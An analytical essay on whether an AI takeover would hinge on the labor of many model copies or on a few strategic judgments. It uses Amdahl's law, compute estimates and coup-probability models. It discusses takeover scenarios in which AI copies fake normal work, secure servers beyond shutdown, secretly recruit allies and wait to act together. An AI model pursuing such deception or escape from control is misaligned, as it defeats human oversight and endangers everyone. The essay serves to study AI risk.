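# Does seizing a decisive strategic advantage take many workers or a few good judgments?

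## What does it mean for the work of seizing power to be parallel or serial?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, even if they combine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014, when he asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to take control of the world. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may require much more than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

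Writers on AI risk disagree about what it would take for AI to seize a decisive strategic advantage, partly because a developer can run many copies of one trained model at once, each on its own task. On the volume view, enough copies could overpower human institutions even if none were cleverer than a skilled person. Holden Karnofsky argues for this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, based on the likely size of an AI population. Earning money, persuading people and scanning software for flaws are all easy to divide among copies, so each additional copy increases the total work done.

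On the judgment view, taking power depends on a few strategic judgments about aims, allies, targets, timing or concealment, which set the purpose of all later work. A mistake in any one of them can make the plan fail, and adding workers does not improve them.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman hold a third view in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expect intelligence to have diminishing returns in long-range strategy, because the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate plans to work. If they are right, better strategists, human or machine, have little advantage over ordinary ones.

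### Parallel, serial and tightly coupled work

Work is embarrassingly parallel when it can be split into pieces that different workers can do with almost no communication. For example, if fifty friends each take one puzzle from a stack of fifty easy Sudokus, they finish the stack in about the time one puzzle takes.

Work is serial when each step needs the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hard Sudoku, whose blanks depend on each other, so solving it takes a long chain of deductions. A hard puzzle may take no more total effort than a stack of easy ones, but extra solvers speed up only the stack, because they can divide the puzzles among themselves.

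Tight coupling is a different property. Decisions are tightly coupled when changing one changes the right choice for the others. Someone planning a wedding, for example, has to choose a date, a venue and a guest list. Moving the date from June to January rules out the garden, and booking a small hall instead shortens the guest list. These choices don't have to be made in a fixed order, and one person can consider them all together. But if three people each make one choice without conferring, the choices may not fit together.

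Liu and colleagues also formally define the line between parallel and serial. They call a problem parallel if a circuit can solve it in very few successive steps (a power of the logarithm of the problem's size) without needing an explosive number of components side by side. They call every other problem inherently serial, and they prove that in certain sequential decision problems even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial. The proof rests on a widely held but unproven assumption in complexity theory. It also concerns the general case, so particular instances may have parallel solutions, and a rough parallel answer may be good enough in practice. That last point matters in a struggle for power because a contender only needs a plan that beats its rivals' plans, even if it isn't optimal.

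### Amdahl's law

The standard result on how much extra workers can help comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967) argued against colleagues who wanted to gain speed by joining many processors together. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for data housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. He thought engineers might halve that share but probably couldn't cut it to a third of its size, so housekeeping alone would limit the speedup to five to seven times.

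His paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears his name takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that one worker needs one unit of time for a whole job, and let s be the serial fraction, the share of that time which goes on work that nobody can divide. With N workers the serial part still takes s. The rest, 1 − s, takes (1 − s)/N if the workers share it equally. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

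speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s.

If a campaign takes 10,000 worker-days and 100 of them are sequential decisions, s is 0.01, so no number of copies can make the campaign more than 100 times faster. A thousand copies finish the 9,900 divisible worker-days in 9.9 days and the whole campaign in about 110 days. A million copies finish the divisible work in about 14 minutes but still need 100 days for the decisions.

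| Copies | Days to finish | Days if every copy thinks and works ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 199 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 109.9 | 11.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.01 | 10.0 |

Going from a thousand copies to a million saves about ten days. Thinking ten times faster cuts the 100 days of decisions to 10, assuming those days consist entirely of thought. If the decision-makers spend half of them waiting for an ally's answer or a rival's next move, thinking ten times faster leaves 55 days.

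It is not settled how much faster AI systems would think than people. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book on AI risk, argues that brains work far more in parallel than in series and that computers can generally calculate much faster. A forum post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, calls it sloppy to compare a chip's clock speed with the firing rate of neurons, and recommends comparing total throughput instead. Throughput is the wrong measure here because the serial term in Amdahl's formula depends on how fast a single chain of reasoning runs. Throughput adds up across copies, so it can be very high even when each chain runs slowly.

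*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) is the main reply to Amdahl. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs, in which 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was serial, on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula limits the speed-up for such programs to roughly 110 to 200 times, but the group reported 1,016 to 1,021 times after enlarging the problems to suit the machine. Gustafson argued that people with more processors take on bigger jobs in the same time, and that the serial part hardly grows.

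The same reasoning helps the volume view. A group with a million copies and 110 days could run a much larger campaign than the one of 10,000 worker-days, spending the same 100 days on decisions and 9.9 million worker-days on carrying them out. But Gustafson's serial part consisted of things like loading the program, which takes as long for a big problem as for a small one. A campaign a thousand times larger may well require more decisions about whom to trust and what to hide, in which case the serial part grows along with the job.

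Amdahl's formula is also an upper bound, because it ignores the time workers spend coordinating. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested it on teams of one to five AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by themselves). Each team had twenty programming subtasks. In the most parallel version eighteen were independent, and in the most serial version sixteen depended on one another. Parallel jobs gained the most from extra agents and serial jobs gained almost nothing, as the formula predicts. Across all versions, the median speed-up was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. When the agents divided the work among themselves it was 0.88, slower than one agent alone. They overwrote each other's files, and their median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Five agents on small coding jobs are weak evidence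 about a million copies of a better model, but the number of pairs that may need to coordinate grows faster than the number of workers. If any two copies may talk to each other, a million copies form about 500 billion pairs.

Working in parallel also duplicates learning. According to *SquidAgent* (2026), a paper on when to run agents in parallel, a lone agent explores a task once and reuses what it has learned, whereas parallel workers must each rediscover the same conventions and assumptions. If each of a million copies needed half a day for this, the campaign would take only half a day longer, but the copies would use 500,000 worker-days of computing, fifty times the size of the original job.

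### Labor and judgment

In the worked example, the serial part is decisions and the parallel part is labor. Most arguments about AI and power rely on the same pairing, often implicitly. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of people working with AI agents, assumes it. In that model, agents can divide up the routine subtasks, and novel human judgment takes the place of Amdahl's serial fraction. Amdahl's law doesn't require this modelling choice, and Amdahl's own serial part was clerical. Whether work can be divided is a separate question from whether it calls for judgment, and all four combinations occur.

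Parallel labor is the familiar kind. For example, a group checking a million files for a known type of software flaw can give each file to a different copy.

Serial labor gets much less attention. Liu and colleagues discuss cellular automata, rows of cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the row above. One of these, Rule 110, has only eight simple rules and takes no judgment to apply, but in general a distant row can be reached only by working through the rows before it. An intruder in a computer network may face a similar constraint if each machine holds the password to the next, and so may an army that has to put recruits through a ten-week course. Using more copies does not shorten such work, and using wiser ones does not shorten it much.

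The judgment view concerns judgments made in series. For example, a plotter sounds out a colonel, the colonel's answer determines whether it is safe to approach the garrison, and the garrison's answer determines the date of the coup.

Judgment can also come from parallel search. A staff can draft a hundred plans, play each one out separately and keep the best. This works only as well as the staff can recognize the best plan, and the number of possibilities to try grows rapidly as plans get longer. A million copies are enough to try every sequence of nineteen two-way choices, but forty such choices allow about a trillion sequences. Liu and colleagues cite results on mathematics problems in which one longer chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among many shorter attempts using the same total amount of computation. Mathematics has definite answers, which politics mostly lacks, so the result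 does not transfer directly, but it counts against the assumption that many quick opinions can replace one long deliberation.

Amdahl's law describes how long work takes and does not account for whether decisions are right. If the campaign in the example depends on an alliance with the wrong general, it still fails with a thousand copies, but after 110 days instead of 10,000. Calculating speed-ups therefore cannot settle the dispute between the volume view and the judgment view, although it does show how little a larger workforce gains once the divisible work is nearly done.

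### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that can be broken into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, but it need not be faster at tasks humans can already do.

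In the formula, a collective superintelligence has a very large N, which shortens only the divisible part of a job. A speed superintelligence shortens the thinking in both parts. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. It raises one counterexample, that groups often contain people with different knowledge, but then points out that a single fast mind could also vary its approach from one moment to the next.

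The formula leaves out quality because quality affects which decision is reached. Barak and Edelman compare speed superintelligence to a processor's clock speed and collective superintelligence to massive parallelism, but they call quality superintelligence poorly defined and presume that it would emerge once speed and parallelism passed some threshold. If they are right, enough copies running fast enough would eventually produce better judgment too, and the two sides would mostly be arguing about how much computing that takes. If they are wrong, a group could have an enormous number of fast, competent copies and still choose the wrong ally.

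### The marginal test

Almost every seizure of power has involved both labor and judgment, so finding either in the record proves little. It is more useful to ask of each case who supplied the labor, and whether more workers or a better decision would have changed the outcome if everything else had stayed the same. For example, we could imagine the losing side with a tenth more soldiers or hackers but the same plan, or with the same numbers but a different target. Sometimes either change would have been enough, and sometimes neither would. The answers are always partly guesswork because nobody can rerun the events.

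The last part of the question is needed because workers and decisions can substitute for each other. Suppose that a plotter with forty followers wins over a general, and the general's ten thousand soldiers take the capital. The extra workers made the difference, but they were the general's, and the plotter got them by choosing the right ally. If the general had led the plot himself, the soldiers would have come with his position, meaning control of an office, armed unit, network or system that an actor already holds when the attempt begins. Copies of an AI model raise the same issue. A million copies on a company's servers are the company's workers for as long as the company directs them and can switch them off.

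## Why might sheer numbers of workers be enough?

Training an AI model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training a model has enough hardware to run a very large number of copies. This fact is the basis of Karnofsky's 2022 argument on Cold Takes. He took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing it would take to train and run a model as capable as a person. He supposed that a developer trains such a model in about 2036, and that it can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer.

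In Karnofsky's example, training a model takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year (about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds). He puts this at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and at over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces.

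The 300 million figure measures total work, in years of work by one copy, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, 300 million copies could run at once on the same chips. If a larger set of chips did the training in four months, 900 million could. Karnofsky also compares the number of workers without adjusting for the hours they work. A copy that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people on a 40-hour week.

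The copies then earn money as engineers, scientists and traders, and use it to buy hardware for more copies. They also research how to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly produce a population of billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one.

Next they need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property and servers that humans cannot easily shut down. Human allies could buy it in their own names, or the copies could take over a company's servers while faking their normal work. From there they recruit more allies, develop weapons, build military equipment and break into computer systems, until they can overpower everyone else.

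None of these steps requires superhuman insight. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast, who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about the copies too.

### What the argument assumes

The copies must match skilled people at everything the plan requires, including long projects and dealing with strangers. Because they run on the same weights, they are likely to have the same weaknesses. If one copy negotiates badly, a million probably do too, and they would have to find humans to negotiate for them.

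The AI copies must also act together. Karnofsky takes this as a premise, adding only in a footnote that they have many options, such as emailing each other. But acting together requires them to be on the same side as well as able to communicate. Karnofsky considers the objection that rival companies and governments would have their own AI systems, and replies that what matters is how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. That is true only if the rivals' systems join the attack or at least refuse to help stop it. If half the copies worked loyally for the defenders, the attacking copies would only match them in number and would have to fight the humans as well.

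Finally, the copies need enough time before humans respond. Chips and data centers take time to build, so a population that has to grow quickly would do better to rent existing hardware, and plenty may be available. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that most of the world's AI computing probably serves users other than the leading developers, although the top labs may capture a much larger share within a few years.

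Karnofsky accepts that humans could shut down the main concentrations of servers if the threat became obvious to everyone. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in civil wars and revolutions quickly go from "not fighting" to fighting once they see a chance of success. This suggests that the final warning would be short, but it does not show that the copies could spend months or years earning, recruiting and building unnoticed.

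### Where the argument relies on judgment

Karnofsky's copies have to choose well at several points, and he says little about how they would do it. He writes that a large population would probably "find some way to achieve security from human shutdown". His appendix gives several examples, including secret allies, faked work and a deal with a government, but his conclusion does not depend on any one of them.

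Having many options helps when the copies can try them separately and a failure does little harm. If each attempt to find a flaw in a piece of software has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. Secret recruitment is different because a single report can expose the plan. If each person the copies approach has an independent 1% chance of reporting them, approaching 500 people has a better than 99% chance of exposing the plan. The copies would do better to approach a few carefully chosen people.

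Timing raises a similar problem. In Karnofsky's main scenario, the copies mostly behave while they wait for an opportunity to act together. Some have to recognize the opportunity, and all the others have to hold back until then. He allows for scattered incidents caused by individual systems and assumes that the world keeps using AI anyway. If one copy in a million acted too early each day, 300 million copies would cause 300 incidents a day. It is unclear whether people would keep using AI after that many incidents.

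Defenders of the volume view can answer that human-level copies have human-level judgment by definition, and that people with ordinary judgment have carried out successful revolutions. Their claim is then that ordinary judgment is good enough with enough labor behind it, which is more plausible than the claim that judgment doesn't matter. But the copies would still have to avoid or survive the mistakes that ordinary people make.

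### How many copies could run?

The hardware in Karnofsky's example is far beyond what any company had in 2025. In October of that year, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that the chips OpenAI used for running models could do about 10^25 operations a day. At that rate, 10^30 operations would take about 270 years. At Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations per second for each copy, the same chips could run only about 1.2 million copies.

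Epoch AI got a different answer by counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI's models produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and by that measure the output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

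Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covered only tasks that AI systems could already do, and Epoch AI warned that these systems could not fully substitute for human workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough figure for that of the human brain gave only about 100,000 workers.

Earlier forecasts were of a similar order. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast of 3 million parallel copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, offers a rough cross-check for early 2026. It estimates that the world's chips could run about 6.8 million agents on the best models.

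The most recent estimate is much higher because it includes hardware that manufacturers have yet to deliver. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, bases its estimate on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips. It calculates that shipments from 2025 through 2027 would be enough for tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Delays in building data centers could postpone the date when all this hardware is in use.

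| Source | Hardware | Number | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | One developer's, about 2036 | About 300 million | A human-level copy running for a year |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's, 2025 | 7 million | The output of one human worker, on tasks AI could do |
| 01.me | Worldwide, early 2026 | 6.8 million | An agent producing 100 tokens a second |
| Li and Bye | Worldwide, from 2025–2027 memory shipments | Tens to hundreds of millions | One continuous session of a top model |

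Li and Bye's range equals the working hours of between about a tenth and a half of Karnofsky's 1.3 billion full-time workers, and it is for a date about nine years earlier. But they count only hours, and they note that the quality of agents' work varies. Their figure also covers all the new hardware in the world, whereas Karnofsky's copies all start with a single developer. A similar population could follow one plan in 2027 only if the copies coordinated across many companies or took over hardware that belongs to others.

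The same chips can run more agents if each agent is weaker. Li and Bye's central estimate is about 1.9 billion agents at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Someone who mainly needed simple, divisible work done might prefer having more agents. A smaller number of better agents would probably be more useful for choosing an ally or deciding when to act.

### Could anyone use so many workers?

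In 2022, a critic of Karnofsky's argument found a takeover plausible but doubted that hundreds of millions of new workers could all do something useful within a year or two. A manager at a commodity trading firm who suddenly received a million extra staff would first have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy. A million drones watching a city may be fairly easy to direct, but a thousand office workers are harder because they have to do things in the right order and avoid getting in each other's way.

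The copies' research would also take time to pay off. Companies have to build prototypes, run trials and get regulatory approval before they can sell most physical products, and competitors would lobby against them in the meantime. The critic conceded that research might be easy to divide among many copies, that firms would have years to prepare and that more capable AI systems could manage the rest.

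The AI companies' finances provide some evidence for this doubt. Li and Bye calculate that if the leading developers keep growing fivefold a year, their revenue will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. That is less than the $2.6 to $5.3 trillion that would come from selling only a fifth of the planned computing at current prices. Li and Bye do not know whether demand will grow fast enough to prevent a glut of agents.

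A glut would make it harder for the copies to earn enough to pay for more copies, since there would be too few paying jobs for them. But it might help copies trying to grow in secret, because idle chips would be cheap to rent.

The critic also thought the conclusion did not depend on such large numbers. If governments came to see AI as vital to their security, they might develop it in hardened sites with independent power supplies, staffed by people with little contact with the outside world. Such a site could serve as the AI headquarters, and humans would have handed it over knowingly. The copies' main advantage would then be their position, and a tenth as many might do just as well.

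Karnofsky's appendix includes a scenario that starts with even fewer AIs. If humans deliberately kept the number of AI systems small, he suggests, a single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and use the money it made to rent more computing power. The large population would result from those first moves. This makes his warning more robust, since it no longer depends on humans running hundreds of millions of copies, but the outcome depends more on which servers and people the first few copies choose.

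### Speed is a separate advantage

The best-known recent version of the argument relies on the workers' speed and quality as well as their numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. He expects that the hardware used to train such a system could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and says this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. In a later essay that year, he wrote that such systems are likely if current trends continue for only another year or two.

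He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses who take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. They could do as much as 500 million people at ordinary speed if the work can be divided among them, but when each step depends on the one before, only the tenfold speed helps.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. On work that can be divided perfectly, these copies would do the same amount of work as 50 million equally able copies running at human speed. On serial work, where each step depends on the one before, they would be 50 times faster than the larger group.

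The copies' speed also supports Karnofsky's assumption about time. If officials take a week to decide how to respond to a warning, copies thinking ten times faster have the equivalent of ten weeks to plan around them. Amodei adds that the physical world, or the software the copies use, may respond too slowly for the copies to benefit fully from their speed.

Amodei concludes that the copies would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", but he assumes they are both faster and more able than people, so his conclusion does not show that numbers alone would be enough. He also takes strategy seriously, warning that a government could use such a system as a "virtual Bismarck" to advise it on diplomacy and war. But when he describes how the copies might divide their work, he lists statecraft and relationship building alongside software design, cyber operations and research, as if these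 were independent tasks. If the choice of ally determines which networks are worth breaking into and which weapons are worth building, the copies working on statecraft have to make that choice before most of the others can usefully begin.

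## Why might a few judgments decide the outcome, and can greater intelligence improve them?

Suppose some officials want to overthrow their government and need an ally. The general who commands the garrison could give them the capital overnight, but only if hardly anyone knew beforehand, so they would have to keep the group small and act before rumors spread. The trade unions could shut down the country, but thousands of members would have to know the plan. The officials could not hope to keep it secret, and would do better to wait for a strike or a disputed election. These decisions are closely linked, because the choice of ally affects both how much the officials can conceal and when they should act.

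Extra workers do not help with these choices, and mistakes have serious consequences. A government that survives a coup attempt can arrest the plotters, replace the garrison's officers and start watching the unions. An AI developer that caught copies of its model preparing a takeover could switch them off, and other developers would have good reason to inspect their own models.

Bostrom calls the ability to make such choices well "strategizing." In Barak and Edelman's description of his list of "cognitive superpowers" that an AI system might develop, strategizing means making long-term plans to achieve distant goals. The list also includes hacking, technology research, economic productivity, social manipulation and the ability to improve AI systems. On the judgment view, strategizing matters most because it directs the others, for example by choosing what to hack.

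### Can strategy be separated from resources?

In 2025, a writer on an AI safety forum proposed that people worried about losing control of AI should watch for "strategically superhuman agents", meaning AI agents that are better than the most capable human teams at carrying out strategy in the real world. Terms like "artificial general intelligence" don't specify which abilities matter, and the writer thought the important ones were the skills of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. If anyone built such an agent with neither goals compatible with human interests nor limits that people could enforce, the writer would consider humanity to have lost from that day.

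A commenter imagined a small agent on a laptop, with neither safeguard and very little money, and doubted that humanity would have lost. The writer replied that this agent would not qualify, because the definition covers action in a particular situation, including the means to carry it out. An agent sealed inside a simulation would have no strategic power, however well it reasoned. The commenter remained doubtful, since even the most capable groups of people are not very powerful without resources. But the commenter agreed that an AI with better-than-human strategy and $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

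The writer's reply makes the definition defensible but much less useful for deciding whether labor or judgment matters more. If strategic power includes money and workers, an agent could become strategically superhuman by acquiring more of them while its judgment stayed the same. A fairer test would give two agents the same $10 billion and measure how much more the better strategist achieves.

Resources partly result from earlier strategy, and a good enough strategist might turn $1 million into $10 billion, but that could take a long time. In a related discussion, one commenter guessed that a firm with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective each year. At that rate, the firm would need about 14 years to double its effectiveness.

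Another commenter pointed out that people will have AI advisers too, so the best groups of humans will keep getting better. The writer accepted this but expected AI agents to be able to copy most of the improvements. But if an AI agent discovers a better way to choose allies, its human opponents may also be able to learn it by watching the agent.

### A chain of five judgments

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production helps show why quantity may not make up for poor judgment. He called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, making a product takes many tasks, and the product's value depends on the quality of the work on each task, multiplied together. A firm cannot make up for one careless worker by hiring several more careless workers.

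The same multiplication applies to a seizure of power that depends on several linked judgments. Suppose there are five (the aim, the ally, the target, the timing and what to conceal), and each has an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it were right. The chance that all five are right is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 95% chance instead, the chance that all five are right rises to about 77%.

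Labor can be added as one more factor. If p is the chance of getting each judgment right, n is the number of judgments and L is the chance that the workers successfully carry out a sound plan, then

chance of success = pⁿ × L

L cannot exceed 1, so extra labor cannot raise the chance of success above pⁿ. With five judgments at 0.8, raising L from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the chance of success from 16% to 32%. A rival with five judgments at 0.95 and L at 0.5 has a 39% chance. But good judgment helps little when labor is very short. If the workers have only a 5% chance of carrying out the plan, judgments at 0.95 give less than a 4% chance of success, and adding workers would help far more than improving judgment.

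The result also depends heavily on how many judgments the plan requires:

| Linked judgments | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 95% of the time | Each right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 82% |

A mediocre strategist whose plan needs two judgments does slightly better than a good one whose plan needs ten. Improving one judgment also helps more when the others are already good. In a plan that needs five, raising one judgment's chance of being right from 0.8 to 0.95 adds about 6 percentage points to the plan's chance of success if the other four are at 0.8, but about 12 if they are at 0.95.

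These probabilities are invented, and the model is harsher than most real situations because it treats every mistake as fatal. If plotters who judge correctly 80% of the time notice and repair half their mistakes in time, they do as well as plotters who judge correctly 90% of the time, and their chance of success rises from 33% to 59%. Ability may also vary between plotters. Suppose half of them always judge correctly and the other half are right 60% of the time at each step. The average is still 80%, but a plotter picked at random succeeds 54% of the time, because the mistakes are concentrated in plots that would probably have failed anyway.

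### When a failed attempt can be repeated

Extra labor can get past the ceiling if it allows more attempts. Three independent attempts with a 33% chance each give a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, and ten give 98%. With ten attempts and no penalty for failure, better judgment would hardly matter, and the contender would mainly need enough workers to keep trying. The dispute between the volume view and the judgment view therefore depends partly on whether the contender can try again after failing.

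If each failure alerts the opponent and halves the next attempt's chance of success, three attempts give a 48% chance of succeeding instead of 70%, and even an unlimited number give only about 52%. The attackers may also learn from failure. If a first failure taught them enough to raise the chance of each judgment being right from 0.8 to 0.9, and the defenders learned nothing, two attempts would give a 72% chance. The outcome depends on which side learns more from a failure, and attackers who are imprisoned or switched off learn nothing.

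A plotter cannot secretly practice on a general the way an attacker can repeat a search for software flaws thousands of times. A large population of AI copies might make ten attempts at once, so that defenders could not learn from an earlier failure. But those attempts would not be independent if every copy misjudged generals in the same way.

### Does long-range strategy have a ceiling?

Barak and Edelman doubt that a better strategist could raise p well above the human level, which both sides of the argument so far assume. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI system far better than people in many fields, and they expect AI to surpass people at software engineering and hacking. They are doubtful about plans that take years and involve many people, such as running political campaigns in several countries or secretly building laboratories.

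Predicting an event further ahead takes more skill and data, and the event itself also becomes more uncertain. Weather forecasters with powerful computers do much better than simple rules for days or perhaps weeks ahead, but then their advantage disappears. Barak and Edelman argue that beyond some horizon, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using a rule of thumb, which takes only modest skill. So extra intelligence helps most in predicting events a moderate time ahead, where questions are hard but analysis can still answer them.

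They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. An engineer's bridge design can be tested before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can confidently assess a ten-year strategy until someone has tried it. In a struggle for control, they expect humans assisted by AI systems with short-term goals to hold their own against an AI with long-term goals, because having long-term goals would give that AI little advantage.

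Barak and Edelman also expect long-range strategy to be hard to train. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action might lead to a dead end, the share of attempts that reach a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of actions. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each action, 36% of attempts get through 20 actions, but only 0.6% get through 100. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could return to an earlier position and try a different move, but a system learning to make alliances in the real world could not.

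One objection is that an AI with no advantage in elaborate plans could choose a simple one. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay suggested that such an AI would use its engineering skill to break into as many computers as possible. In the product model, this means reducing n instead of raising p. Barak answered a similar point by saying that hacking is a fairly well-specified task, since people already catalog and score security flaws. That makes it a short-term skill, which defenders could use too. Barak and Edelman also suggest that AI could help people build software with mathematically provable security.

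If Barak and Edelman are right about the ceiling, though, the contest depends more on labor. Contenders who are equally good at choosing allies and when to act can differ only in resources, position and luck. The ceiling is reassuring only if humans also keep control of most of the AI systems that do short-term work, and Karnofsky's scenario is dangerous because humans lose that control.

### The Swedish test scores

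Barak and Edelman argue that leadership needs less analytical ability than other skilled work, citing Swedish men's army entrance test results from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average score above the mean (standard deviations) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
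| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Executives of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored about a third of a standard deviation lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

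The Swedish tests use a nine-point scale with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so the highest possible score is only about two standard deviations above the mean. This makes the comparison with three standard deviations misleading, although the large-firm executives' average of 6.7 was still far below 9.

A bigger problem is that the scores show who becomes a chief executive, but not whether a cleverer executive would do better. A commenter on the essay noted that if any other trait matters, choosing people partly for that trait will lower their average score. Suppose that sixteen unrelated traits, including the test score, matter equally for running a company, and that boards appoint people from the top one in a thousand on all sixteen combined. Their appointees would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on the test, almost exactly the Swedish figure, even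 though a higher score would always make an executive better. Medical schools, by contrast, select largely on exams, so doctors' scores should be high whether or not medicine needs more intelligence than management.

The table counts against the idea that cognitive ability outweighs everything else in leadership. With only four equally important traits, the same calculation gives 1.7 standard deviations. The scores also rise with the size of the firm, which counts slightly against Barak and Edelman's view because larger firms presumably involve more people and longer plans. They reply to critics who think companies undervalue intelligence that firms paying so much for executives would probably have noticed the mistake by now. Even if that is right, it applies only to differences among people, and an AI system might be outside the range these scores cover.

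### What AI forecasting results show

Forecasting is a better test of the ceiling, because a strategist has to predict what allies and opponents will do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people in many fields are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve, and that the remaining mistakes are "irreducible error" caused by randomness in the events themselves. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

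Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a poor guide because it rewards fast sequential calculation, which few real tasks require. They would measure power, the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. They would rather stop capable AI systems from acquiring power than rely on giving them good goals. The commenter with the laptop agent takes a similar position.

At the time of the prediction, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems and a team of its Pro forecasters answer the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team scored 20 points below the Pros on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

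The gap then narrowed faster than most people expected. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that the AI team was 1.25 points behind the Pros on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team won many of its questions by larger margins. Individual Pros still looked stronger than individual AI systems, and nine of the ten Pros beat every AI system.

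In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-platform questions, which often concern one-off events. The institute warned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate how they would have done on newer questions.

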